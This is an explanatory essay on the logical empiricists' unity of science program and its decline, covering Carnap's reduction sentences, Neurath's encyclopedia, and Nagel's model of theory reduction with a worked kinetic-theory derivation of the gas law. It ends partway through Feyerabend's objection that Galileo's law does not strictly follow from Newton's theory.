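# The unity of science program and why it declined

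## What does it mean to say that science is one?

The unity of science is the thesis that the sciences form one system, or the aim of making them one. Its best-known advocates were the logical empiricists, also called logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists who worked at first mostly in Vienna and Berlin. From the 1920s they combined empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world rests on experience, with modern logic. They held congresses and launched an encyclopedia devoted to the unity of science. By the late 1950s their successors had worked out a proposal for explaining every science, step by step, through physics. From the 1970s on, most philosophers of science turned away from that proposal.

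People use the phrase "unity of science" for several different theses, which has caused much confusion. The philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam began *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958) by remarking that the expression is common but hard to define exactly. In a 1969 magazine review, *Science friction*, the philosopher J. O. Urmson wrongly credited Otto Neurath with the thesis that all the laws of the other sciences reduce to those of physics, which Neurath had denied. Neurath was a social scientist in the Vienna Circle, the discussion group from which logical empiricism grew. As Frost-Arnold shows in *The Large Scale Structure of Logical Empiricism*, he and Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, wanted one language for the sciences, which is a much weaker demand.

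### One fever, four kinds of unity

A doctor sees a patient with malaria caused by the parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The doctor notes chills, a temperature of 40 °C, and the fever's tendency to return every second day, which physicians have known about since antiquity. A chemist describes the same episode differently. Parasites burst out of red blood cells, and the debris triggers immune signals that raise the level of prostaglandin E2, a small molecule that acts on the brain's temperature control. Are the doctor and the chemist doing one science or two?

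Chemistry and medicine have one subject matter if there is a single physical world and patients are wholly part of it. Then, once the chemist has accounted for all the molecules in a patient, no vital force or other extra ingredient remains for the doctor to study.

Oppenheim and Putnam define unity of language as the reduction of all scientific terms to those of a single discipline, so that chemical or physical terms would replace "fever" and "chill". Neurath required less. Ordinary talk of patients, thermometers and days would do, as long as scientists in different fields could state their findings in it.

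Unity of laws requires that the doctor's two-day rule follow from the laws of chemistry, and those in turn from the laws of physics. Unity of method means that the doctor and the chemist answer to the same standards of evidence and explanation. The doctor's claim that a drug shortens the illness and the chemist's claim that prostaglandin raises the temperature must both hold up in a fair comparison with cases where the drug or the molecule is absent.

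A person can consistently accept one of these and reject another. Someone may grant that only chemistry goes on in the patient and still doubt that the two-day rule follows from chemical laws, perhaps because the timing depends on the life cycle of one parasite, which in turn depends on accidents of evolution. Two people can also share a language without sharing any laws. If they agree to call any reading above 38 °C a fever, either of them can check the thermometer, even though neither has derived any law.

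Whether the sciences share a method is also a separate question from whether they share a subject matter. A physician who believes in an immaterial soul can run the same drug trial as a materialist colleague. German-speaking thinkers around 1900, among them Wilhelm Dilthey, Heinrich Rickert and Max Weber, debated whether the study of human beings needs its own method, which would work through understanding and values, while the natural sciences look for general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) traces that debate back to Kant. Someone who agrees with Dilthey could accept that a patient consists of molecules and still insist that no assay will reveal what the illness means to that patient.

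In Oppenheim and Putnam's scheme, unity of laws brings unity of language, but not the reverse. They reason that if chemistry explains every observation that the doctor's theory explains, scientists can in principle do without the doctor's special terms and lose no explanation. Sharing terms, however, does not by itself explain anything. Oppenheim and Putnam also mention a stronger condition, that the laws of the one basic discipline should themselves be connected. If every science reduced to physics, but physics consisted of two unconnected theories, few people would call the result one science. They thought this condition too hard to make precise and did not impose it, though they did rule out merely joining several sciences in a conjunction and calling it a unified theory.

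### Reduction and its relatives

To reduce one theory to another is to show that the second implies or explains the claims of the first. Physicists reduced optics to electromagnetism, for example, by showing that light is an electromagnetic wave. Reductionism is the much broader claim that all the sciences reduce, in principle, to one, usually physics. A person can accept every reduction that scientists have achieved so far and still reject reductionism.

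Reductionists disagree about how closely higher-level phenomena must be tied to physical ones. Tahko, in *Unity of Science* (2021), calls reductionism strict when it identifies each higher-level phenomenon with some complex physical one. On that view, the fever is a certain molecular process and nothing more. Weaker reductionists accept a relation short of identity. Either way, reduction needs statements that connect the doctor's terms with the chemist's, which philosophers call bridge laws. Eliminativists take the most extreme position and want scientists to stop talking about the higher-level phenomenon altogether. Reduction does not require this. Tahko argues that a fever can have its whole basis in its parts while doctors still properly use the word.

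A special science is any science other than fundamental physics. Chemistry, biology, psychology and economics are all special sciences, so nearly all scientists work in one.

A natural kind is a grouping that supports scientific laws or generalisations. A doctor who has studied some patients infected with *Plasmodium vivax* can predict a fair amount about the next one, so these patients are a good candidate for a natural kind, while patients who came in on a Tuesday are not. Fever is harder to classify, because influenza, malaria and some cancers all produce it, and it is not obvious how much is true of fevers in general. Such cases matter to the dispute over reduction because if the groupings useful to doctors cut across those useful to chemists, a law about one may have no neat counterpart among laws about the other.

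Monism and pluralism are expectations about how many accounts a subject will need in the end. A monist about malaria expects parasitology, immunology, chemistry and epidemiology to merge into one complete account. A pluralist thinks medicine may always need several separate accounts. The pluralist can still accept unity of method, by holding every account to the same standards of evidence, and can still believe that they all describe the same physical patient.

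### A claim about the world, a forecast or a rule

Whichever kind of unity people have in mind, they may be asserting it in quite different ways, and different evidence bears on each.

Some people who say that science is one are making a claim about the world. Tahko treats unity as an "ontological ideal", the idea that something connects the things in reality, for instance that some of them are parts of others. If fevers and molecules are connected in this way, they were connected before anybody had heard of molecules, and they would stay connected if medical research stopped.

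Others make a forecast about finished science. Oppenheim and Putnam use the name "unitary science" for a science whose laws all reduce to the laws of one discipline, and they say that it does not yet exist. They think scientists could achieve it, and give empirical and practical reasons, but admit that no one may ever succeed. A forecast like theirs can fail even if the corresponding claim about the world is correct, because the derivations may be too long or too difficult for anyone to carry out. Oppenheim and Putnam call it hopelessly impractical to derive one person's behaviour directly from elementary particles, and put their hopes instead in a chain of shorter steps.

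Unity can also serve as a rule for research, which is to look for connections and not assume that a boundary between university departments marks a boundary in nature. Kant held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw the unity of science as an ideal that reason sets for inquiry, not as a reflection of a unity that investigators find in nature. Such a rule should be judged by whether it is useful, not by whether it is true. It can also mislead. The philosopher William Wimsatt describes reductionism as a set of working habits, including looking for causes inside a system and simplifying its surroundings. An investigator with those habits will learn a great deal about the malaria patient's blood but may be slow to notice the swamp behind the house.

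Oppenheim and Putnam's "working hypothesis" was a forecast they judged credible enough to act on, and they recommended that scientists do so.

An objection to one of these claims is misdirected when a critic presents it as a refutation of another. Patrick Suppes observed in 1978 that the vocabularies of the scientific specialities were drifting further apart. This is a fair objection to the prediction that specialists will come to talk alike. As Frost-Arnold points out, it does not refute Carnap's thesis, which concerned what scientists could in principle express in one language. Carnap himself had said that in practice they often do not bother to do so.

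### Before the Vienna Circle

Hopes for a single science are much older than logical empiricism. Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing the French *Encyclopédie* in 1751, and by 1772 it had grown to seventeen volumes of text and eleven of illustrations, according to History Today's *Diderot’s Great Encyclopedia*. The editors linked the articles by cross-references rather than proofs, so the work was only loosely unified. D'Alembert hoped for more. Johnson's *D’Alembert, Jean Le Rond (1717–83)* (1998) quotes him as saying that the universe would be "one fact and one great truth" to anyone who could take it in from a single point of view. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, was less hopeful in the 1830s. *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte* arranges the sciences in a hierarchy from the simplest and most general phenomena to the most complex: astronomy, physics, chemistry,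 physiology and "social physics", later renamed sociology, with mathematics ahead of them all. Comte thought that each science depends on the ones before it but does not reduce to them, and he objected to physiologists who treated the study of society as an appendage of their own field. The *Positive Philosophy* describes the ultimate perfection as representing all phenomena as aspects of one general fact such as gravitation, "if such perfection could be hoped for". Comte thought it could not, because human intellect was too narrow and the universe too complex. Even a proof that chemical effects come from gravitation between atoms would be so hard to apply that chemistry would remain a separate study. Comte concluded that the "only necessary unity is that of Method".

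The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach found unity in the subject matter of the sciences, without making physics fundamental. In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), he called physics "but a portion of a larger collective body of knowledge" and proposed that all the sciences deal with the same elements, such as colours, sounds, pressures and times. For example, a white ball turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp, and it also turns yellow for a person who has taken santonin, a drug that affects colour vision. The yellow is the same element whether an investigator relates it to the lamp, which is physics, or to the observer's body, which is the study of sensation. Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, note that interpreters still argue over what these elements are, and they stress Mach's principle of the economy of thought, on which scientific laws are efficient summaries of experience. Mach wrote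 in *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry* that a mind with limited powers "has every reason for proceeding economically". The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who considered energy fundamental, turned unity into a public cause. He declared the twentieth century the "Monistic century", presided over the first meeting of the International Committee of Monism in Hamburg in 1911, and published *Monism as the Goal of Civilization* two years later. His monism was a whole worldview, broader than the expectation that a subject will end up with one complete account. The Vienna Circle's manifesto, however, took up Mach's slogan of unity of science without metaphysics.

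### What "decline" means

The program has declined in the sense that fewer philosophers now defend global reduction, the view that every science reduces in principle to physics. Tahko judges that almost nobody still believes in unifying the sciences the way the strong reductionists proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in 2024, describes four decades of scholarship that challenged monism and reductionism and took a growing interest in pluralism. Both accounts are specialists' descriptions of their own field rather than surveys, but they agree.

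The decline mainly affected the stronger claims about unity. A chemist who works out how prostaglandin raises body temperature has explained something about fever in terms of its parts, and a philosopher who rejects global reduction can accept that explanation. Many who gave up on the unity of laws still believed in one physical world. Tahko still defends a modest unity, on which all the sciences study natural kinds in the same basic sense of the term.

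A position can lose supporters without being wrong. If the two-day rhythm of malaria follows from the laws of physics, it does so whether or not any philosopher still expects to see the derivation. Philosophers drop a position when somebody refutes it, but also when its old defenders retire or students find another question more exciting, and from the outside these can look much alike.

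## What did the logical empiricists want to unify, and how?

In 1929 Rudolf Carnap, the mathematician Hans Hahn and Otto Neurath wrote a manifesto for the Vienna Circle that set unified science as the goal. They also wanted to rid science of metaphysics, by which they meant claims that no observation could count for or against. Their aims were social as well as intellectual, and they linked the Circle's work to attempts to reform schools and reorganise economic life. They wrote that the scientific outlook "serves life and life receives it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*).

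Neurath had tried to plan an economy before he tried to unify science. In 1919 he headed the Central Planning Office of Bavaria's short-lived socialist government, and from 1921 to 1934 he worked on housing and adult education in socialist Vienna. He wrote in 1931 that "common planned action is possible only if the participants make common predictions". A city that wants to build flats needs an engineer's forecast of what the drains can carry, a doctor's forecast of how tuberculosis spreads in crowded rooms and an economist's forecast of rents. The city cannot plan the flats unless someone can combine these forecasts.

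Carnap came to the subject from logic, and for several years he and Neurath disagreed about what a unified science would look like.

### Carnap's system of definitions

Carnap set out his first version in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*, 1928), usually called the *Aufbau*. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had tried to define the concepts of arithmetic in purely logical terms, and Carnap wanted to do something similar for every concept in science. He proposed a "constructional system" that starts from a very small base of concepts and defines each further concept using only those introduced earlier. Similarly, defining an uncle as a brother of a parent lets us rewrite any sentence about uncles without the word "uncle" and lose no information.

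The base that Carnap worked out in most detail consists of one person's "elementary experiences", which are whole moments of experience not yet divided into colours, sounds and feelings. Because these moments have no parts from which a colour could be picked out, Carnap grouped remembered experiences by their similarities and used a suitable class of them to represent a colour. He called this procedure quasi-analysis. From sensory qualities he constructed physical things, then other people's minds, and finally cultural objects such as customs and states.

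The result is a unity of concepts. A historian's "state" and a physicist's "mass" belong to the same family tree, and by placing them there, the sciences are "recognized as branches of the one science", as Carnap writes in a passage quoted in *Carnap and the unity of science* (Pincock 2003). In the same passage, Carnap leaves the building of the whole system to unified science and takes on only the logical groundwork himself.

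Carnap also allowed for more than one base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a system for the theory of knowledge, which starts from experience, from one for the theory of science, which starts from physics and its laws. Many readers still took the *Aufbau* as an attempt to prove that science is as certain as sensation and need not assume that physical objects are real. A dissertation, *Epistemology and Unity of Science in Carnap's "Aufbau"* (2000), rejects that reading as unsupported by the text. The freedom to choose a base supports the dissertation's view, since a philosopher who thought only experiences were real would be unlikely to offer physics as an alternative starting point.

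### Neurath's boat

Neurath objected to starting from private experience. Someone who predicts on Monday that a kettle will boil in ten minutes at a certain setting, and checks the prediction on Tuesday, needs a clock and words that mean the same on both days. Neurath remarked that Robinson Crusoe today is related to Crusoe yesterday just as Crusoe is related to Friday. So even a castaway has to use a language that other people could share, and a report like "red here now" can't be used to check anything later.

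In 1931 Neurath proposed to replace the language of private experience with what he called physicalism. Scientists were to speak about public things, events and processes in space and time, including human behaviour, but they did not have to use the vocabulary of physics. He meant physicalism as a rule about language and avoided turning it into a doctrine about what the world is made of.

The language Neurath had in mind was based on everyday speech. In his 1932 article on protocol sentences, the statements in which scientists record observations, he wrote that we begin with ordinary language and its "imprecise, unanalyzed terms" and purify it of metaphysical elements. He kept a half-joking list of forbidden words, among them "ego" and "substance". But he did not expect to eliminate vagueness. Words like "seeing" and "microscope" each cover many things, and he thought that making one part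 of the language more precise often made another part vaguer.

Neurath's model of an observation report states that at 3:17 Otto recorded that at 3:16 he had told himself that at 3:15 he had perceived a table in the room. The wording looks clumsy because each added detail is there to give a colleague something to check. Otto may have been hallucinating, or he may have misremembered. If the report conflicts with a well-supported theory, scientists may decide to discard the report and keep the theory. No class of statements is safe from revision, and Neurath compared scientists to "sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea". They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they never reach a dry dock where they could start again with the best materials.

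Karl Popper, who was working in Vienna on his own theory of scientific method, complained that Neurath's approach allowed arbitrariness, since a scientist could protect any theory by discarding awkward observations. Popper had a point, because Neurath gave no firm rule for when to discard a report. But Popper's own "basic statements" also depended on scientists' decision to accept them, which they could in principle reverse. In practice, other people can check the reported observations for themselves, which limits arbitrariness in both accounts.

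Carnap accepted much of Neurath's criticism and gave up private experience as the language of science. At first he wanted to replace it with a more exact language, a physical one built on measurements, into which scientists could translate every statement of every science. This was his boldest claim about a common language, and he withdrew it in 1936.

### Why "soluble" has no definition

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, explained the withdrawal with a very ordinary word. "Soluble in water" is a disposition term, meaning that it describes how a thing reacts under certain conditions. Suppose that scientists already understand "x is put into water at time t" and "x dissolves at time t". The obvious definition would be:

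*x is soluble if and only if, for every time t, if x is put into water at t, then x dissolves at t.*

Carnap then considered a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody had ever put it into water, and nobody ever would. In the logic he was using, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Here A is the claim that the match is put into water, which is false at every time, so the "if" statement is always true and the definition implies that the match was soluble. But wood does not dissolve in water.

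Changing the definition to "x is put into water and dissolves" only moves the mistake. A sugar lump that somebody eats dry would then count as insoluble. Carnap's solution was to give up on a definition and introduce the word with a weaker kind of statement, which he called a reduction sentence:

*For every x and t, if x is put into water at t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.*

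The condition about water now comes before the whole statement. If somebody puts the thing into water, we can use the sentence to determine whether it is soluble. Otherwise we can't, because the sentence is true whether or not the thing is soluble.

| What happens to the thing | Verdict of the first definition | Verdict of the reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody puts it in water and it dissolves | Soluble | Soluble |
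| Somebody puts it in water and it does not dissolve | Not soluble | Not soluble |
| Nobody ever puts it in water | Soluble | None |

Scientists can shrink this gap by adding laws, for example that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so by this law the burnt match was not soluble. If nobody has ever put a substance in water, its solubility remains undetermined, at least until someone finds another law that covers it. Carnap thought this openness suited researchers. A definition would settle all the untested cases at once, and researchers would have to revoke it when they learned more, whereas they can add new reduction sentences and keep the old ones.

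Logicians in 1936 had no accepted account of statements about what would happen if something were done, which is a problem for the common reply that "soluble" can be defined as "would dissolve if put in water." Applying that definition to a match that no longer exists also requires knowing what would have happened to it in water, and people can only know that from laws about wood.

Carnap's second example was the strength of an electric current. Physicists can measure it by the heat produced in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that the current deposits from a solution. Each method provides its own reduction sentence. A single reduction sentence, like the one for "soluble", makes no claim about the facts because it only sets out how to use a new word. But several together can imply, for instance, that when the needle moves by a certain amount, the current will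 deposit a certain quantity of silver per minute, which is a factual claim. The meaning of a scientific term can therefore depend on laws that scientists had to discover, so the unity of language is not quite as separate from the unity of laws as it first seems.

The problem with the burnt match also undermined the older hope of translating science into statements about experience. Carnap's example was the sentence that there was a round black table in his room at 4 p.m. on 6 May 1935. Empiricists had proposed to translate it into a long series of statements such as "if somebody is in the room and looks in this direction, that person sees such and such". If the room had no table and nobody was there to look, the original sentence would be false, but every statement in the series would be true because, as with the match, its "if" clause would be false. Carnap noted that his own 1928 book had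 made this mistake. Lutz notes in *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories* that by 1939 Carnap described reduction sentences as only one of two ways to relate abstract scientific terms to observable ones.

### A common language without common laws

After 1936 Carnap still held that the sciences share a language, but in a weaker sense. He now claimed that every term of biology, psychology and social science is *reducible* to a common stock of terms, meaning that a chain of definitions or reduction sentences leads from the term back to that stock. Such a chain does not guarantee that scientists could rewrite their sentences without the term.

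Carnap also changed his mind about the common stock of terms. The "physical language" includes the quantitative terms of physics, such as the strength of an electric field. Carnap wrote that he and his colleagues had really been thinking of the "thing-language", the everyday language we use for the perceptible things around us, and particularly of its observable terms. He called a term observable for a person who can apply or withhold it after a few observations. "Red" is observable for someone with normal colour vision, but "electric field" is not observable for anyone, because people need instruments to detect one. Carnap thought that physics could manage with an even smaller base of visual terms alone, since a deaf person with suitable instruments can determine the pitch of a sound.

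Carnap relaxed the thesis further because of a medical example. Suppose that only some patients with a certain disease develop a particular symptom. Doctors may want a word for people who would develop the symptom if they caught the disease. If doctors cannot produce the disease, they cannot test a healthy person for this disposition and can only wait to see whether that person falls ill. Carnap called such a term confirmable but not testable. The term might become testable later if somebody found a chemical in the blood that always accompanied the disposition. He considered confirmable but untestable terms legitimate, so he required only that the terms of science be confirmable by way of observable things.

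Carnap brought these results together in his 1938 essay "Logical Foundations of the Unity of Science". He concluded that the terms of all the sciences reduce to one narrow class of terms from the thing-language. But he wrote that the laws of science were not yet unified, and that nobody could yet derive the laws of psychology and social science from those of biology and physics. He knew of no scientific reason why this should remain impossible forever, and he described a single system of laws as an aim for the future.

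Carnap also explained in the essay why a common language matters when the laws remain separate. A car manufacturer who wants to predict sales has to combine knowledge of engines, the effects of fumes and vibration on the human body, how easily people learn to drive, and how much money they have. If the terms of these fields had no logical connection, nobody could derive a prediction from all of them together.

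This argument is very close to Neurath's, and there is some evidence that he influenced it. *Carnap on Unity of Science* discusses Carnap's 1963 autobiography, in which he recalled that Neurath's emphasis on the "interdependence of all decisions" had made a strong impression on him. Carnap also recorded in his diary, *Tagebuch 28. XII. 1937*, that on 21 February 1938 he reworked the essay in response to comments from Neurath and the American philosopher Charles Morris. He did not write down what the comments were, so it is uncertain whether they influenced his caution about laws.

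### The forest fire and the encyclopedia

In 1931 Neurath used the example of a forest fire to argue for combining the sciences. Whether a particular forest burns down depends on the weather and on whether people intervene, and nobody can predict their intervention without knowing something about human behaviour. No single kind of law, whether chemical, biological or sociological, covers an actual fire.

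For example, a forester may know how many dry weeks it takes before a spark will set pine needles alight. A sociologist may know that the farmers nearby burn their stubble in late August and that the volunteer fire brigade is slow to assemble during the harvest. Together they can predict a serious fire in a dry August. They need to be able to talk about the same forest and the same week, which they can do in ordinary words without deriving the farmers' habits from the chemistry of combustion.

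The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the example with the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because scientists need many other hypotheses to derive the prediction. Neurath extended the idea from hypotheses to whole sciences. Someone who predicts an event outside the laboratory usually relies on several sciences.

Unified science therefore need not be a pyramid. Neurath used "system" for a complete and precise hierarchy in which everything follows from a few principles, and he criticised Comte, Ostwald and Carnap for encouraging that ideal. His alternative was the "encyclopedia", which is everything that scientists accept at a given time, including the gaps and the vague words. He compared any well-ordered parts of it to little islands that scientists should try to enlarge, and he expected scientists to connect them.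 He saw no reason to think that the islands would ever merge into a continent, and he expected one encyclopedia to replace another as knowledge changed.

This proposal is weak because almost any collection of sciences could qualify. The forester and the sociologist would satisfy Neurath if their statements were compatible and they could make predictions together, and he offered no measure of how unified their knowledge was. Carnap's requirement is easier to check, at least in principle, because someone can ask for the chain of reduction sentences for any term. But the sciences could meet it in full even if foresters and sociologists never talked to each other.

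### The congresses and the International Encyclopedia

Neurath wanted scientists to work on unification together, and he began organising them. He left Austria for the Netherlands in 1934, when the political situation turned against the socialists. That September, at the end of an international philosophy congress in Prague, he proposed a series of International Congresses for the Unity of Science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were held in Paris (1935), Copenhagen (1936), Paris again (1937), Cambridge, England (1938), Cambridge, Massachusetts (1939) and Chicago (1941). In 1936 he founded an institute to support the congresses and ran it with Morris and the physicist Philipp Frank.

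The largest undertaking was the *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science*, which Neurath edited with Carnap and Morris. He compared its layered design to an onion. Twenty introductory pamphlets, in two volumes on the foundations of the unity of science, would form the centre, and more specialised volumes would surround them. Only the pamphlets appeared. Neurath told Time magazine that he wanted to fit the disciplines together so that "advances in one will bring about advances in the others". The project also had a political purpose. *John Dewey and the Logical Empiricist Unity of Science* (2012) describes it as a fortress for the scientific outlook at a time when politics was extremely hostile to that outlook.

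The first number, *Encyclopedia and Unified Science*, by Neurath, Bohr and colleagues, came out in 1938, and its contributors had different kinds of unity in mind. Carnap wrote about language. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote about a scientific attitude that everyone could learn, not only scientists. He saw this attitude as the only alternative to prejudice, dogma and coercion. Russell called the unity of science "essentially a unity of method".

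Russell's examples show that sciences can also be connected when the same mathematics fits two very different subjects, without either being reduced to the other. Astronomers had applied the theory of gases to the stars, since a large collection of stars behaves in some respects like a collection of molecules. A British mathematician in Tokyo had studied earthquakes and then used the results to analyse vibrations in the footplates of locomotives.

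### Were they all reductionists?

Some logical empiricists, at some times, wanted to reduce every science to physics, though later critics often attribute this aim to the whole movement. Moritz Schlick, around whom the Vienna Circle had formed, had a view of psychology that left it no laws or methods of its own. Wolters (2018) argues that the movement's philosophy of biology failed because its members knew little about biology and concentrated on reduction and on attacking vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special life force. They therefore overlooked the problems that biologists were working on. Their preoccupation with reduction is better evidence of reductionism than their opposition to vitalism, which is only weak evidence.

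*Doomed in advance to defeat?*, a study of Dewey's letters to Neurath, Carnap and Morris in the late 1930s, reports that while preparing to write for their Encyclopedia, he objected to reducing one theory to another. He contributed anyway because he considered the project socially important.

But the charge is wrong as a description of the whole movement. Neurath rejected the pyramid outright and insisted that talk of electrons is irrelevant to predicting how social groups behave. Russell, an ally of the movement, pointed out in 1938 that physicists had discovered the laws of large bodies before those of atoms, and that the older laws remained valid for most purposes. He suggested that social scientists might likewise find laws that hold only for large numbers of people, without deducing them from the behaviour of individuals.

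In the early 1930s, Carnap claimed that scientists could translate every scientific statement into the language of physics. Even if he had been right, unity of laws would not have followed. Someone might translate "frightened people overestimate distances" into a long statement about bodies and their movements that physicists still couldn't derive from any law they know. By 1938 Carnap had given up this claim, but he still hoped for a single system of laws.

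Carnap's terminology was easy to misread. When he wrote that the terms of all sciences are reducible to those of the physical language, he meant "reducible" in the sense that "soluble" reduces to "put into water" and "dissolves": if something is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. A chemist can use this reduction sentence without knowing why sugar dissolves.

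## How is one theory supposed to reduce to another?

Carnap hoped for a single system of laws, but he didn't specify how to derive the laws of one science from those of another. Ernest Nagel gave the answer that philosophers have argued about ever since in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel, who was close to the logical empiricists, treated reduction as a kind of explanation. He called the explaining field the primary science and the field whose laws it explains the secondary science.

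Some reductions are fairly simple because both theories use the same terms. Galileo studied falling stones and balls rolling down slopes, and Newton later covered these and the planets with one theory. Both men wrote about distances, times and accelerations. Nagel was more interested in secondary sciences that use terms the primary science lacks. For example, thermodynamics, the science of heat, uses the term "temperature", which does not appear in Newton's mechanics of masses, positions and forces.

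### Connecting, then deriving

With trivial exceptions, any term in the conclusion of a valid argument must also appear in its premises. So nobody can deduce a statement about temperature by logic alone from statements about the masses and speeds of molecules. Nagel argued on these grounds against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that could foretell the future in every detail because it knew the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces between them. If this being reasons only by logic, it can't foretell that a bowl of soup will be at 60 °C, because temperature appears in none of its premises.

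Nagel therefore set two conditions. *Connectability* requires a bridge law linking each term the primary science lacks, such as "temperature", to terms it has. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the secondary science follow logically from the bridge laws and the laws of the primary science.

Scientists can meet the condition of connectability and still be unable to derive one theory's laws from another's. Suppose a doctor knows that a certain number of malaria parasites in the blood always produces a fever. This connects "fever" with "parasites", but the doctor cannot turn a law about parasites into a law about fevers, since influenza produces fevers too. If the link ran both ways, so that a patient had a fever if and only if that many parasites were present, the doctor could replace one term with the other in any law. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*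 requires such two-way links to hold in every possible world where the laws of both theories hold, so a coincidence without exceptions would not be enough.

### A gas in a box

Nagel's main example is the gas law, which physicists found by experiment and which holds well for thin gases:

*pV = NkT*

Here *p* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *N* the number of molecules and *T* the absolute temperature, measured from absolute zero (300 K is about 27 °C). Boltzmann's constant, *k*, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The early experimenters knew only that *pV* is proportional to *T* for a given quantity of gas. Writing the constant of proportionality as *Nk* already relies on the idea of molecules.

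The kinetic theory of gases, which is the primary science here, treats a gas as a large number of molecules that obey Newton's laws. Imagine a box of length *L* whose end wall has area *A*, so that *V = AL*. A molecule of mass *m* flies towards the end wall at speed *v*ₓ and bounces back at the same speed, which changes its momentum by 2*mv*ₓ. It hits that wall again after travelling to the far end and back, which takes a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ. The average force it exerts on the wall is the change in momentum divided by this time, or *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Adding up the forces from all *N* molecules and dividing by *A* gives the pressure, and multiplying by *V* then gives:

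*pV = Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the molecules. If the molecules favour no direction, the average squared speed along the length of the box is one third of the average squared speed overall, ⟨*v*²⟩. The kinetic energy *E* of a molecule is ½*mv*², so:

*pV* = ⅓*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩ = ⅔*N*⟨*E*⟩

This result belongs entirely to mechanics. It has the same left-hand side as the gas law, so the gas law follows from it if temperature and mean kinetic energy are related like this:

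*T* = (2/3*k*)⟨*E*⟩

At 300 K, this bridge law gives each molecule a mean kinetic energy of 3/2 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A helium atom with that energy travels at nearly 1,400 metres per second, and a nitrogen molecule, which is about seven times heavier, at just over 500.

Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, gives a physical reason for the bridge law linking temperature to mean kinetic energy. Two gases fill the two halves of a cylinder, with a piston sliding freely between them. The piston moves until the pressures on both sides are equal, but equal pressures could come from many slow molecules on one side and a few fast ones on the other. The piston then keeps jiggling under the uneven impacts, which passes energy to the slower side. On average, this exchange stops only when the mean kinetic energies are equal. In thermodynamics,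 two bodies have the same temperature once they have been in contact long enough to reach this kind of equilibrium, so mean kinetic energy behaves as temperature should.

The derivation needs more than Newton's laws. It assumes that the molecules are tiny compared with the distances between them, that they exert forces on each other only when they collide, and that they lose no energy in collisions. Nagel's version also needs a statistical assumption that Newton's laws do not imply. He divides the box into small regions and the range of possible velocities into small intervals, and assumes that a molecule is equally likely to be in any combination of the two. Nagel still thought it reasonable to call the derivation a reduction to mechanics, because Newton's laws are the most general of its premises and physicists can vary the others to suit different gases.

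### Definition, correlation or identity?

People who say their milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules, and many have never heard of kinetic energy. Nagel therefore concluded that the bridge law linking temperature to mean kinetic energy does not simply state what "temperature" means. The law might be a convention, since nobody can measure the energy of single molecules in a gas with a thermometer, and physicists could decree that temperature serves as the measure of that energy. Or it might be a factual hypothesis, which physicists could test by calculating the mean energy from other experiments and comparing the result with a thermometer reading.

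Nagel thought that whether a bridge law is a definition or a testable claim depends on how physicists set out the theory. If the bridge law is their only link between molecules and experiments, they have nothing to test it with, and it works as a definition. If they have already linked the theory to experiments on viscosity and the flow of heat, they can test the bridge law. Carnap had made a similar point about the different ways of measuring an electric current.

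A physicist could also redefine "temperature" as mean kinetic energy and do without a bridge law. Nagel replied that this changes the subject. The physicist would derive a sentence that looks like the gas law, but the law experimenters discovered was about temperature as thermometers measure it. Someone would still have to show that temperature in the old sense corresponds to temperature in the new sense.

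Even if the bridge law is a fact, it could be a correlation or an identity. In a correlation, two properties always occur together, while in an identity there is only one property, described in two ways. Measurements on gases fit both readings equally well. Tešić points out that a correlation is enough for the derivation. Only an identity shortens the list of things that exist, as it did with light and electromagnetic waves. An identity also removes the question of why temperature and mean kinetic energy always go together, which remains if they are merely correlated.

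The temperature of a gas can plausibly be identified with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but this identity doesn't hold for temperature in general. The radiation inside an empty oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. Some philosophers think such cases, which they call multiple realizability, are a general obstacle to reduction.

### Galileo's law is false

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), attacked Nagel's other condition, derivability. He chose the apparently harmless case of Galileo and Newton, which needs no bridge laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies implies that a stone falls with constant acceleration if air resistance is left aside. By Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the centre of the Earth. If *g* is the acceleration at ground level and *R* the radius of the Earth, about 6,371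 km, the acceleration at height *h* is:

*g* × *R*²/(*R* + *h*)²

For small heights this is less than *g* by a fraction of about 2*h*/*R*, which comes to roughly 0.03% for each kilometre.

| Height above the ground | How much weaker gravity is than at ground level |
|---|---|
| 20 metres | 0.0006% |
| 1 km | 0.03% |
| 10 km | 0.3% |
| 400 km | 11.5% |

A stone dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds. According to Newton's theory, it lands some five millionths of a second later than it would if gravity had its ground-level strength all the way down. Galileo could not have noticed the difference, but it means that his law does not strictly follow from Newton's theory. Newton's theory and a true description of the Earth together imply that the stone's acceleration changes as it falls, which contradicts Galileo's law that the acceleration is constant. To derive Galileo's law exactly,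 a physicist would have to add the false premise that gravity near the Earth does not vary with height.

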